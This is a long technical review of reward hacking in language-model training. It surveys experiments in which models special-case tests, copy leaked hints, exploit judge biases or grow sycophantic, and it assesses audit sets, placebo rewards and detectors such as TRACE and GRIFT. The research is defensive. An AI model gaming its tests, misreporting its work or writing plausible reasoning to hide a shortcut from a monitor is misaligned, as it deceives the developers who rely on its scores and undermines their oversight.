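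Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the contaminated fine-tuning, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. To test whether the smaller models needed more bad examples, the researchers built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. With 5 per cent hacks, cheating began later in all three models tested, but Llama-3.2-3B still reached a cheating rate of about 80 per cent.

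Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, and contrast this with earlier work in which a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough, whatever the size of the dataset. Their experiment can't separate the effect of proportion from that of number, because raising the proportion from 5 to 20 per cent in a set of 2,000 also raises the number of hacks from 100 to 400.

The behaviour also spread to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding tasks, the models could see up to three tests per problem, and a monitor model checked for solutions that copied values from these tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 per cent before any training to 38 per cent after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3 per cent after fine-tuning and reached 17 per cent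 only after reinforcement learning. The monitor's agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increases are large.

Removing every hack from the fine-tuning set kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model reached a true success rate of about 78 per cent, the highest of any remedy tried. Lowering the reward for detected hacks also worked fairly well. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests reduced cheating, but the stricter of two wordings also reduced true success to zero.

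A model doesn't always end up cheating when developers leave bad examples in its training data. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles, with hacks making up 10 per cent of the demonstrations. Its method, VARL, uses a discriminator to reward outputs that resemble the demonstrations, much like adversarial self-imitation. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to near zero, while accuracy came close to that of a model trained on the true reward.

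The paper suggests that once cheating becomes common, the discriminator treats it as a sign of the model's own work. Suppose half of the model's outputs are hacks, compared with 10 per cent of the demonstrations. A perfect discriminator shown equal numbers of each would then give a hack a 17 per cent chance of being a demonstration (0.1 out of 0.6) and an honest solution a 64 per cent chance (0.9 out of 1.4). This could stop cheating from taking over, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell so low, because such a discriminator would by itself pull the model towards the 10 per cent rate in the demonstrations.

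### Right answers after the wrong reasoning

A perfect filter would solve the problem in those experiments, but Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found a case where it doesn't in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with several tests each, one of which was wrong. One task was to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass that test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

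1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It hacked 28 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem, used a judge model to find the honest ones and kept one of these at random. After further checks, they had 146 examples and no known hacks.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with the instruction removed, as if the model had written them in response to an ordinary request. They call this *re-contextualization*.

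On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on honest solutions but left the instruction in place, and its hacking rate fell. Both runs used the same filter, and the main difference was the prompt paired with the solutions in training.

The filter didn't check the written reasoning included in the solutions. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and identified one as wrong in 20 per cent. In the problem about the smallest number, it considered adding a condition to satisfy the wrong test before it wrote a correct program. That reasoning makes sense under the original instruction, but training on it with the instruction removed teaches the model to think about special-casing when nobody has asked it to.

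Training on examples that end honestly can still make a model hack more often. Suppose that, given an ordinary request, a model considers special-casing 5 per cent of the time and goes through with it in 40 per cent of those cases, so it hacks 2 per cent of the time. After training on the filtered examples, it considers special-casing 30 per cent of the time and goes through with it in only 20 per cent of those cases, so it hacks 6 per cent of the time. A model that already considered special-casing in nearly every attempt would hack less after this training, because it could hardly consider it more often but would go through with it less often.

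Tests on other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's filtered solutions with the instruction removed raised the hacking rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in.

These tests also addressed another possible explanation, *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs pass on its traits through patterns with no visible meaning. Subliminal learning works mainly between copies of the same model, but the effect also appeared in other models, so it can't be the whole explanation. It may still have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

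One reader of the post suspected that the filter had removed the problems that invite hacking and kept those where hacking is awkward. The remaining examples would then contain talk about hacks that the model had no good way to carry out. Azarbal and colleagues replied that sampling ten solutions per problem had kept many of the tempting problems. This is largely right, because a model that hacks a problem 90 per cent of the time still has a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one honest solution in ten.

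Another reader doubted that the data were free of hacks, because the judge could make mistakes. Azarbal had read many of the 146 examples and searched the reasoning for words such as "test" and "incorrect". She found two or three hacks that the judge had missed and removed them. The researchers had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

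A third objection is that the post's most striking comparison may make the honest data look more harmful than they are. Re-contextualized training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. But the ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, so it may mostly have taught the model to hack when told to.

Readers also asked what would happen if the researchers trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be very informative. If the hacking disappeared, the reasoning would be its likely cause. She also considered choosing honest solutions that didn't mention the tests. She predicted that halving the mentions this way would shrink the effect by about 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 per cent in the other models.

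A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reversed the method. The model learns less misbehaviour when the training prompt encourages it more than the prompt used to generate the answers did. This reduced deception, writing code just to pass the tests, and favouring a known evaluation metric over sound work. So changing the prompt between generation and training can help or harm, depending on the direction.

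### Changes that don't depend on selection

Africa and Mani studied a wider range of faults. They built 108 deliberately flawed models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the given tests.
- *Emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice.
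- *Sycophancy*, agreeing with users who are wrong.
- Reliance on a spurious correlation, such as guessing a restaurant's rating from the word "ambiance" in a review.

The sycophantic models learned the wrong behaviour from accurate data. In their training examples, users worked out a greatest common divisor correctly and the model confirmed the answer. Every confirmation was true, so a filter for accuracy would have kept every example. But the models also learned to confirm wrong answers, for instance that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

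The researchers then applied seven methods of *consistency training*, which trains a model to agree with itself. Five use the model's own outputs as training labels. These methods choose the most confident of three answers, choose among answers from different sampling procedures, keep answers that agree across formats, have the model revise a draft, or have it score its own answer.

The other two methods, BCT and ACT, use pairs of prompts that differ only in a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion. BCT trains the model to give the same answer to both prompts, and ACT trains it to have the same internal activations.

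| Fault | Share of runs in which it fell, all methods | Average change with ACT (points) | Average change with BCT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Much of the overall reduction in reward hacking comes from ACT and BCT, which lowered it in 39 of their 40 runs. These runs appear to be among the 175 used to calculate the 63 per cent figure. If so, reward hacking fell in only about 71 of the other 135 runs. Diverse sampling and revision each lowered it in 74 per cent of runs, so the remaining three methods must have lowered it in fewer than half of theirs. Sycophancy rose more consistently. ACT and BCT probably made it worse because they use the model's answer to the neutral prompt as the target, and these models already gave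 sycophantic answers to that prompt. Earlier studies had applied the same methods to ordinary models and reduced sycophancy.

If selecting among outputs caused these changes, its effect should be largest when there are many candidates. The researchers varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 in a flawed Llama-3.1-8B. With a single candidate, and so no selection, self-scoring still lowered reward hacking by 22 points and choosing by confidence lowered it by 17. More candidates did no better, or only slightly better. This agrees with the best-of-k proposition, which implies that selection has little effect when the relation between score and fault is mostly flat, as it was here.

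As a further control, Africa and Mani had four flawed models each write their most likely answer to every prompt and train on it, without scores or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70 per cent of runs, by 7.1 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in 80 per cent of runs, but by only 0.8 points, too little to support much of a conclusion. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas choosing answers by confidence raised it by 4.2 points and revision raised it by 7.8. They conclude that training on model-generated labels causes most of the reduction in reward hacking, while selection and revision cause the increase in sycophancy.

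Revision may belong with the previous experiments because it also changes the prompt between generation and training. The model writes its improved answer from a prompt that includes a draft and an instruction to review it, but it then trains on that answer with only the original question as the prompt. This change could affect the model even without selection.

The source of the labels mattered too. When the researchers replaced up to half of them with answers from the original, unflawed 8-billion-parameter model, reward hacking fell further. Answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made the reduction smaller. This suggests that label quality was not decisive, since the stronger model's answers should then have helped at least as much.

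The researchers also sampled answers and kept those preferred by Skywork-Reward-V2, a separately trained reward model. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell again, and sycophancy rose again. A model's bias towards its own answers therefore can't be the only reason sycophancy increased, and replacing self-assessment with an external reward model isn't enough to prevent the increase.

The researchers suggest that reward hacking is brittle and sycophancy is stable, so training for consistency removes reward hacking and reinforces sycophancy. As evidence, they found that answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. This evidence is indirect, because a difference between two models doesn't show how stable a behaviour is within one of them. The pattern also changed with scale, as emergent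 misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased in single runs with 70-billion-parameter models.

The clearest sign of an unintended change came from StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The flawed models scored almost zero (0.003) before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The number of increases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a score so close to zero could hardly fall. But the average increase is substantial, although none of the methods aimed to change this behaviour.

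### Telling the explanations apart

Undetected bad examples are the best explanation for the results of Khalifa and colleagues. When they removed the hacks and left everything else alone, the cheating never developed. If the reasoning in the honest examples or the effect of training on model-written text had been responsible, it should have developed anyway. (The examples came from another model, but a learner that cheats on a few of its own attempts would create the same problem.)

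The same explanation doesn't fit the experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, where the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version whose labels needed no judge. Drift from training on self-generated outputs doesn't fit either, because GPT-4o-mini was trained on its own outputs both with and without the instruction, and its hacking moved in opposite directions. The remaining possible causes are the reasoning in the answers or something else in them that depends on the prompt. The earlier experiment also suggests this, since training on correct answers written with the solution in view sharply lowered maths scores. Filters that use an example's gradient, the change it would make to the model's parameters, may detect traits that checking the answer can't.

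The best evidence for drift comes from Africa and Mani's runs without selection. The labels in those runs came from models that hacked, and nobody had removed the hacks, so training on them should have preserved the fault. Instead, the fault usually weakened. But Africa and Mani had introduced the faults by fine-tuning, and such faults may fade under almost any further training. Fine-tuning the same flawed models on unrelated human-written text would show whether the models' own outputs have an effect beyond that of further training in general.

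## Which measurements show that a proxy no longer tracks the goal?

A team that trains a model on its own outputs rarely knows in advance how the model will fail. The model might learn to give short guesses, rewrite its tests or repeat one wrong answer. The measurements described here only compare the proxy with other evidence about the true objective, so they don't require some idea of what a hack looks like, as classifiers that spot hacked trajectories do.

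### Audit sets

An *audit set* is a random sample of trajectories that the team scores with a trusted, expensive measure, such as an expert's judgement, and never uses for training. The team draws a new sample each round and plots the audited score next to the proxy score. If the proxy score keeps rising while the audited score falls, the proxy has stopped tracking the goal.

The sample size determines how small a change the team can see. If a share p of n random trajectories is correct, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

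±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is near one half, 400 labels give a margin of error of about 5 points, and 100 labels give about 10. A comparison between two rounds is less precise because both figures are uncertain, so two audits of 400 labels each give a margin of about 7 points on the change.

Labelling 100 answers is enough to detect a large failure. In the training loop that Rajput and colleagues ran, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3 per cent while the true rate was at least 14 per cent. An audit that found 14 errors in 100 answers would have a margin of error of 7 percentage points, enough to rule out a true rate of 3 per cent. Detecting rare faults takes more labels. About 1.2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples in *Countdown-Code* were hacks. A random sample of 100 has a 30 per cent chance of containing none of them, compared with less than 1 per cent for a sample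 of 400.

The sample must include trajectories that the selection rule rejected. The next table again uses the example of a hypothetical model that answers carefully, guesses or rambles, and whose developers keep the short answers.

| Batch | Short answers (the proxy) | Right, among selected | Right, among rejected | Right, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 59% | 47% | 50% |
| 2 | 47% | 54% | 64% | 59% |
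| 3 | 69% | 46% | 71% | 54% |

If the team audits only the selected answers, it sees accuracy fall from 59 to 54 per cent between the first two batches, which could easily be chance. Auditing the discarded answers too shows that they are now more accurate than the selected ones, which overall accuracy doesn't yet reveal. The accuracy of the selected answers minus overall accuracy is another form of the earlier covariance formula. If the model copies the selected answers perfectly, this difference equals the change in accuracy after the next round of training, which is −5 points for the second batch.

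Measuring the gap between selected and rejected answers takes many labels. With 200 from each group, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the gap in the second batch would be borderline. The gap can also mislead when a batch mixes easy and hard questions, so the team should compare selected and rejected answers to the same question.

Chance alone can cause false alarms. If a team treats any result outside the 95 per cent margin as an alarm, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one over ten rounds in which nothing changes. It should therefore label a second sample before it stops a run. Harder questions or stricter experts will also lower the audited score. The audit can also overstate performance. If a team tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best audit score, it has made the audit another target, and part of that score will be luck.

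### Comparing like with like

An overall score can rise while the model gets worse at the problems that matter most. For example, on a test with 300 easy questions and 100 hard ones, gains on the easy questions can outweigh losses on the hard ones.

| Questions | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 easy | 210 (70%) | 255 (85%) |
| 100 hard | 40 (40%) | 25 (25%) |
| All 400 | 250 (62.5%) | 280 (70%) |

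The total improves by 7.5 points, but accuracy on hard questions falls by 15. The margin of error on that fall is about 13 points, so even 100 hard questions are barely enough to detect it. The 2025 AIME has seven or eight questions in each difficulty group, so the team would learn very little from it. The team would do better to label equal numbers of easy and hard questions, then weight the two results by each group's real share of the questions to get the total.

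The team should sort questions by difficulty before training, using many attempts by the original model. Sorting by a single attempt can make scores appear to fall when the model hasn't changed. If the model has a 50 per cent chance on every question, the ones it happened to get right look easy, with a score of 100 per cent, but it will average about 50 per cent on them at the next attempt. Training also changes how long the answers are, which moves them between length bands. Sorting questions by the length of the original model's answers keeps the groups fixed.

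Length also distorts comparisons between two models when the judge is a language model that favours long answers. A *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, uses a logistic regression for this. In simplified form, it is

log( P(win) / (1 − P(win)) ) = a + b × tanh(d/s) + c × difficulty of the request

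Here d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of its rival's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh levels off, an extremely long answer counts for little more than a very long one. After fitting a, b and c to the judge's verdicts, the program sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all requests.

Suppose a is −0.2, b is 0.9 and difficulty makes no difference. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than its rival's, the right-hand side is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.76, or 0.48, so the model wins 62 per cent of the time. At equal length it wins 45 per cent. A team that saw only the 62 per cent figure would think the model was better.

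This adjustment can raise a false alarm when answers grew longer for a good reason, such as including a step that users need, because the regression attributes the benefit to length. It is also unreliable if the model's answers are almost always longer than the comparison model's, because the estimate for equal lengths is then a guess about cases that are rare in the data.

### Placebo tests

A score can rise during training for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as the model learning the expected answer format. A *placebo test* repeats the training with a reward that contains no useful information. If the score rises almost as much, the real reward accounts for little of the gain.

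In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several rewards, including one assigned by coin toss regardless of the answer. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
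| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting beat the coin toss by only 5.7 points, and the margin of error for 500 questions is about 5 points, without counting the variation between training runs. Majority voting looks almost as good as an answer key when both are compared with the untrained model.

Random rewards seem to have helped largely by changing how the model writes. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained Python code, which it had no way to run. These answers were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35 per cent, but 28 fits the overall score.) Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 96 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain. Shao and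 colleagues also got a 15-point gain without any training by making the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards have this effect. GRPO's weights average out to zero when rewards are random, so the model shouldn't move in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, which limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token can go from 0.5 to 0.6 but only from 0.02 to 0.024, so tokens that are already likely have more room to grow. When they removed clipping, the model no longer improved reliably. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything directly. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that strong models benefit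 because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute gains from random rewards to leaked test questions. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Both scored zero on a benchmark released later. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. These results are strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500, but leaked questions can't explain every gain from random rewards.

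Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on synthetic maths problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical answers with identical random rewards. One version came from just before the start of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining with more carefully chosen data, and the other from just after. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained.

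They also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without that instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. The 68.5 per cent figure overstates what the training would achieve in practice, because picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect rewards, considers the cause an open question, since the studies it compares used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

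A team can use the test without settling this dispute, but it has to run the placebo on its own model. Random rewards did little for most of the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tried, and made some worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* for a 2026 conference recommends placebo rewards as a standard control. For rejection sampling, the equivalent control is to train on the same number of randomly chosen answers.

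An even easier control is to check the model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared these starting scores in several papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a better prompt.

A placebo test gives a false alarm when the real reward and the placebo quickly produce the same easy improvement, but only the real reward would lead to more with longer training. This may have happened on MATH-500. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models, training with rewards from the answer key had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The comparison should therefore use questions newer than the models, run long enough for the two score curves to separate, and include several runs with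 each reward.

In self-distillation, the signal is the extra information in the teacher's prompt, so the placebo removes or replaces that information. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) did both with Qwen3 models. These models have a *thinking mode* that produces long reasoning before the answer, but the student trained with this mode off. The next table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three maths competitions, also with the mode off. It scored 19.3 per cent before training.

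| What the teacher saw | Teacher's thinking mode on | Teacher's thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

When the teacher used thinking mode, providing a solution to the wrong problem worked as well as providing the right one, and providing no solution worked better than either. Without thinking mode, the student barely improved. Adhinarta and colleagues conclude that the student had learned to reason at length and hadn't needed the solutions. Across the model sizes and settings they tried, the right solution gave the best result in only 3 of 18 comparisons, each time by less than one point.

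It helps to use two separate controls: removing the solution from the teacher's prompt, and swapping it for another problem's solution. Removing it also shortens the prompt, which could itself change the teacher's behaviour, while swapping keeps the prompt's form and roughly its length. But if the training problems are very similar, the other problem's solution may teach the same method, and the swap will then hide how useful the original solution is.

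### Cheap warning signs

A team can compute some warning signs automatically from outputs and test scores it already has. Each can have a harmless cause, so they work best as a reason to run an extra audit. Teams should not use the distance between the old and new policies as a warning sign, because under Russo's formula it measures only the gain in the proxy.

A sudden change in answer length is the easiest sign to track. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small models on new facts from two subjects, using ten methods, which gave 60 models. The models whose answers shrank most also tended to lose the most accuracy. The rank correlation between relative length and change in accuracy was 0.77 for following instructions, 0.81 for MATH-500 and 0.84 for a set of reasoning tasks, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Adding six models from another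 method changed these to 0.80, 0.73 and 0.74. On MATH-500, those six kept their original answer length but still lost 4.3 points, so normal length doesn't show that a model has kept its accuracy.

Longer answers can also be a sign that accuracy has fallen. Shi and colleagues looked at MATH-500 questions that the original model had answered correctly. The fine-tuned models failed on 17 per cent of them when the new answer was close to the original length, on 84 per cent when it was less than a quarter as long, and on 37 per cent when it was more than a quarter longer.

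These figures may not apply to a learner that selects its own attempts. The new facts came from documents, and the training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the models' usual answers. Some methods trained partly on the model's own outputs, but the short training answers are the most likely cause of the shortening. Treating shorter answers as a warning sign would give a false alarm when training removes padding, and also for the training by Fatemi and colleagues, which made answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

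The type of test also affects whether a team detects a decline. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 35 points on four tests that require written answers. The average fell by only 0.4 points on MMLU, where the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed options, so a team that relied on MMLU would have missed the damage.

Falling diversity is another sign. Adhinarta and colleagues counted the structurally different programs among eight solutions to each training problem. Qwen3-14B produced fewer after training with SDPO than after GRPO. SDPO is a self-distillation method whose teacher sees a successful attempt and error messages. But a model that has learned the right answer will also vary less, so this sign is more useful on problems with many valid solutions. Giving the same answer to unrelated questions is a stronger sign,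 and a team can notice it well before the Model Collapse Step.

Tests outside the training data can reveal what a model has lost or failed to learn, even when shortcuts have raised its scores on familiar tasks. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) found that training on two combinatorial problems often raised scores by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb. SDPO's original programming results came from the same problems the models had trained on, with some of the test cases hidden during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead held out half the problems. After SDPO, Qwen3-8B gained 18.4 points on hidden test cases for its training problems but lost 2.5 points on new problems. GRPO raised its score on new problems by 3.7 points.

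Losses were larger across subjects. Training Qwen3-8B on biology questions with SDPO raised its biology score from 30.5 to 52.5 per cent but lowered its materials science score from 59.0 to 32.6 per cent. After training with GRPO instead, it scored 51.0 per cent in biology and 60.5 per cent in materials science.

A falling score can be a false alarm if the model still knows the subject but no longer gives its answer in a format the scoring program can read. In the reasoning tasks used by Shi and colleagues, the share of answers the program couldn't read rose from 6 to 45 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Reading a few dozen of these answers will usually show whether the model has forgotten the subject or only changed its format. Format can also make a model's scores overstate its ability, and *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the improvement outside the training domain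 comes from this.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tried to predict generalisation from the first training update. They measured how closely its direction matched that of an update that would raise the reward on new problems, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). On Qwen3 models, all 24 versions of one self-distillation method scored between −0.21 and −0.07, which suggests training would make the models worse. Yet with a thinking teacher, three of these versions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same competitions by 14 to 25 points when its thinking mode was off. In these cases the measure would have given a false alarm, because it only describes a very small first step.

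## How well do detectors of reward hacking work, and what can be done after an alarm?

An audit set can show that a model has got worse, but not in which unaudited attempts it cheated. Detectors are meant to identify those attempts, or when the cheating began. The simplest is a *chain-of-thought monitor*, a second language model that reads each attempt, including the written reasoning, and judges it. Such a monitor can miss a model that takes a shortcut and then writes a plausible derivation of the answer, so researchers have built detectors that use other evidence.

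### How early does the answer pass?

TRACE, which Xinpeng Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before its answer passes the test used in training. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately each time, and checks each answer with that test. It then plots the pass rate against the share of reasoning kept. A large area under the curve means that the answer passed early.

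Suppose a maths problem has an ID number that contains the answer. A model that copies the number has its answer before it starts reasoning, so it passes even when the program removes nearly all the reasoning. It would usually need most of its steps if it worked the problem out instead. The hypothetical table below uses the average of five pass rates in place of the area.

| Share of reasoning kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
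|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, solved honestly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hard problem, answer copied from the ID | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Easy problem, solved honestly | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

An easy problem can look like a hack because the model can solve it in a line or two. A model that isn't hacking can also pass early on a harder problem if it finds the answer quickly and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it. Developers can compare each score with the original model's score on the same problem. If both models pass early, the problem is probably easy. But a score that rises during training is ambiguous, because genuine learning also makes problems easier for the model.

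### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIFT, a method that detects reward hacking from a response's gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would make the response more likely. GRIFT assumes that copying a hint and solving a problem involve different computations in the network. If so, the two kinds of response should have different gradients even when their text looks alike.

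1. The program picks the five layers that change the model's internal representation most and attaches a small set of extra parameters to each.
2. It computes the response's gradient for these extra parameters only.
3. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. A clustering algorithm, K-means, divides all the fingerprints into two groups.
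5. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group. The group with more honest responses gets the label "honest" and the other gets the label "hacking".

Each response then gets a score

e^(−h) / (e^(−h) + e^(−g))

where h is its squared distance from the centre of the hacking group and g is its squared distance from the centre of the honest one. If h is 0.4 and g is 1.2, the score is 0.69, so the response is more likely a hack.

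Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on small Qwen models. In a maths task (BigMath) and a programming task, the prompts contained a disguised hint that gave away the solution. The researchers labelled a response honest if the model still succeeded when they replaced the hint with a wrong one. The third task, AR-LSAT, has multiple-choice logic questions, so a model can guess the answer. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer, so detection accuracy on this task means agreement with GPT-5.

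The reported F1 scores combine the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Programming | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Maths, steps 5 to 15 of training | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

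The monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, and a stronger monitor might do better. Unlike the other two, GRIFT also had some help from the model that read the 32 sample responses.

GRIFT stops working once hacking takes over. On BigMath, its score fell to 0.16 at step 20, when about 92 per cent of responses were hacks. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between the two. A detector that flagged every response would score 0.96 at that point. (If the score refers to finding the honest responses instead, 0.16 is about what guessing would give.)

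The labels can also make the honest group look cleaner than it is. On the programming task, the expert model rated 94 to 100 per cent of the responses it read from that group as honest. Measured by the test with wrong hints, the honest share was only 55 to 59 per cent. The share in the other group was 9 or 10 per cent, so the expert model had picked the better group, but a developer who trained on that group would still be training on many hacks.

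### How much does filtering recover?

The researchers then used the detectors to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking became dominant, sampled new responses from that version of the model, and kept those with correct final answers. For each detector, they removed the responses it flagged as hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved without the loophole.

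| Training | Maths | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole in the prompts | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Loophole, stopped early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on TRACE's selection | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

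In maths, hacking lowered the score by 42.7 points, and the full procedure with GRIFT recovered 31.4. Stopping early accounted for 24.8 of these, and fine-tuning on a random selection of responses added 1.5. Selecting the responses with GRIFT instead added only another 5.1. With 440 test problems, that last difference could be due to chance, although GRIFT also came first on the other two tasks. In programming, fine-tuning on TRACE's selection or a random one left the model worse than before, so a correct answer alone didn't make a response safe to train on.

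### Dating the start of hacking from training logs

Many tasks, such as giving health advice, have no automatic test. In *rubric-based* training, a judge model scores each answer against written criteria, and the learner may discover that the judge favours something irrelevant. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such biases on purpose, so that they could tell when a learner began to exploit them. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

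reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where a second judge gives a bonus of 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was either particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, and hacking developed in six of the eight combinations.

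Hacking grows gradually, so its starting point depends on the definition. The researchers tracked the average gap between the full reward and the ordinary judge's score, and the share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They smoothed both measures over five steps and found the first step at which both had reached their thresholds. They did this for 12 pairs of thresholds, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. The reference onset is the step that came up most often, and the onset range runs from the earliest step to the latest. A gap of 0.08 means that 16 per cent of answers earned the bonus, so the first hacks come before even the earliest onset.

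The researchers' own detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that searches the training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes what may have changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread. The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a monitor that read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

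| Rewarded feature and task | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code with Opus | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Particular words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | no alarm |
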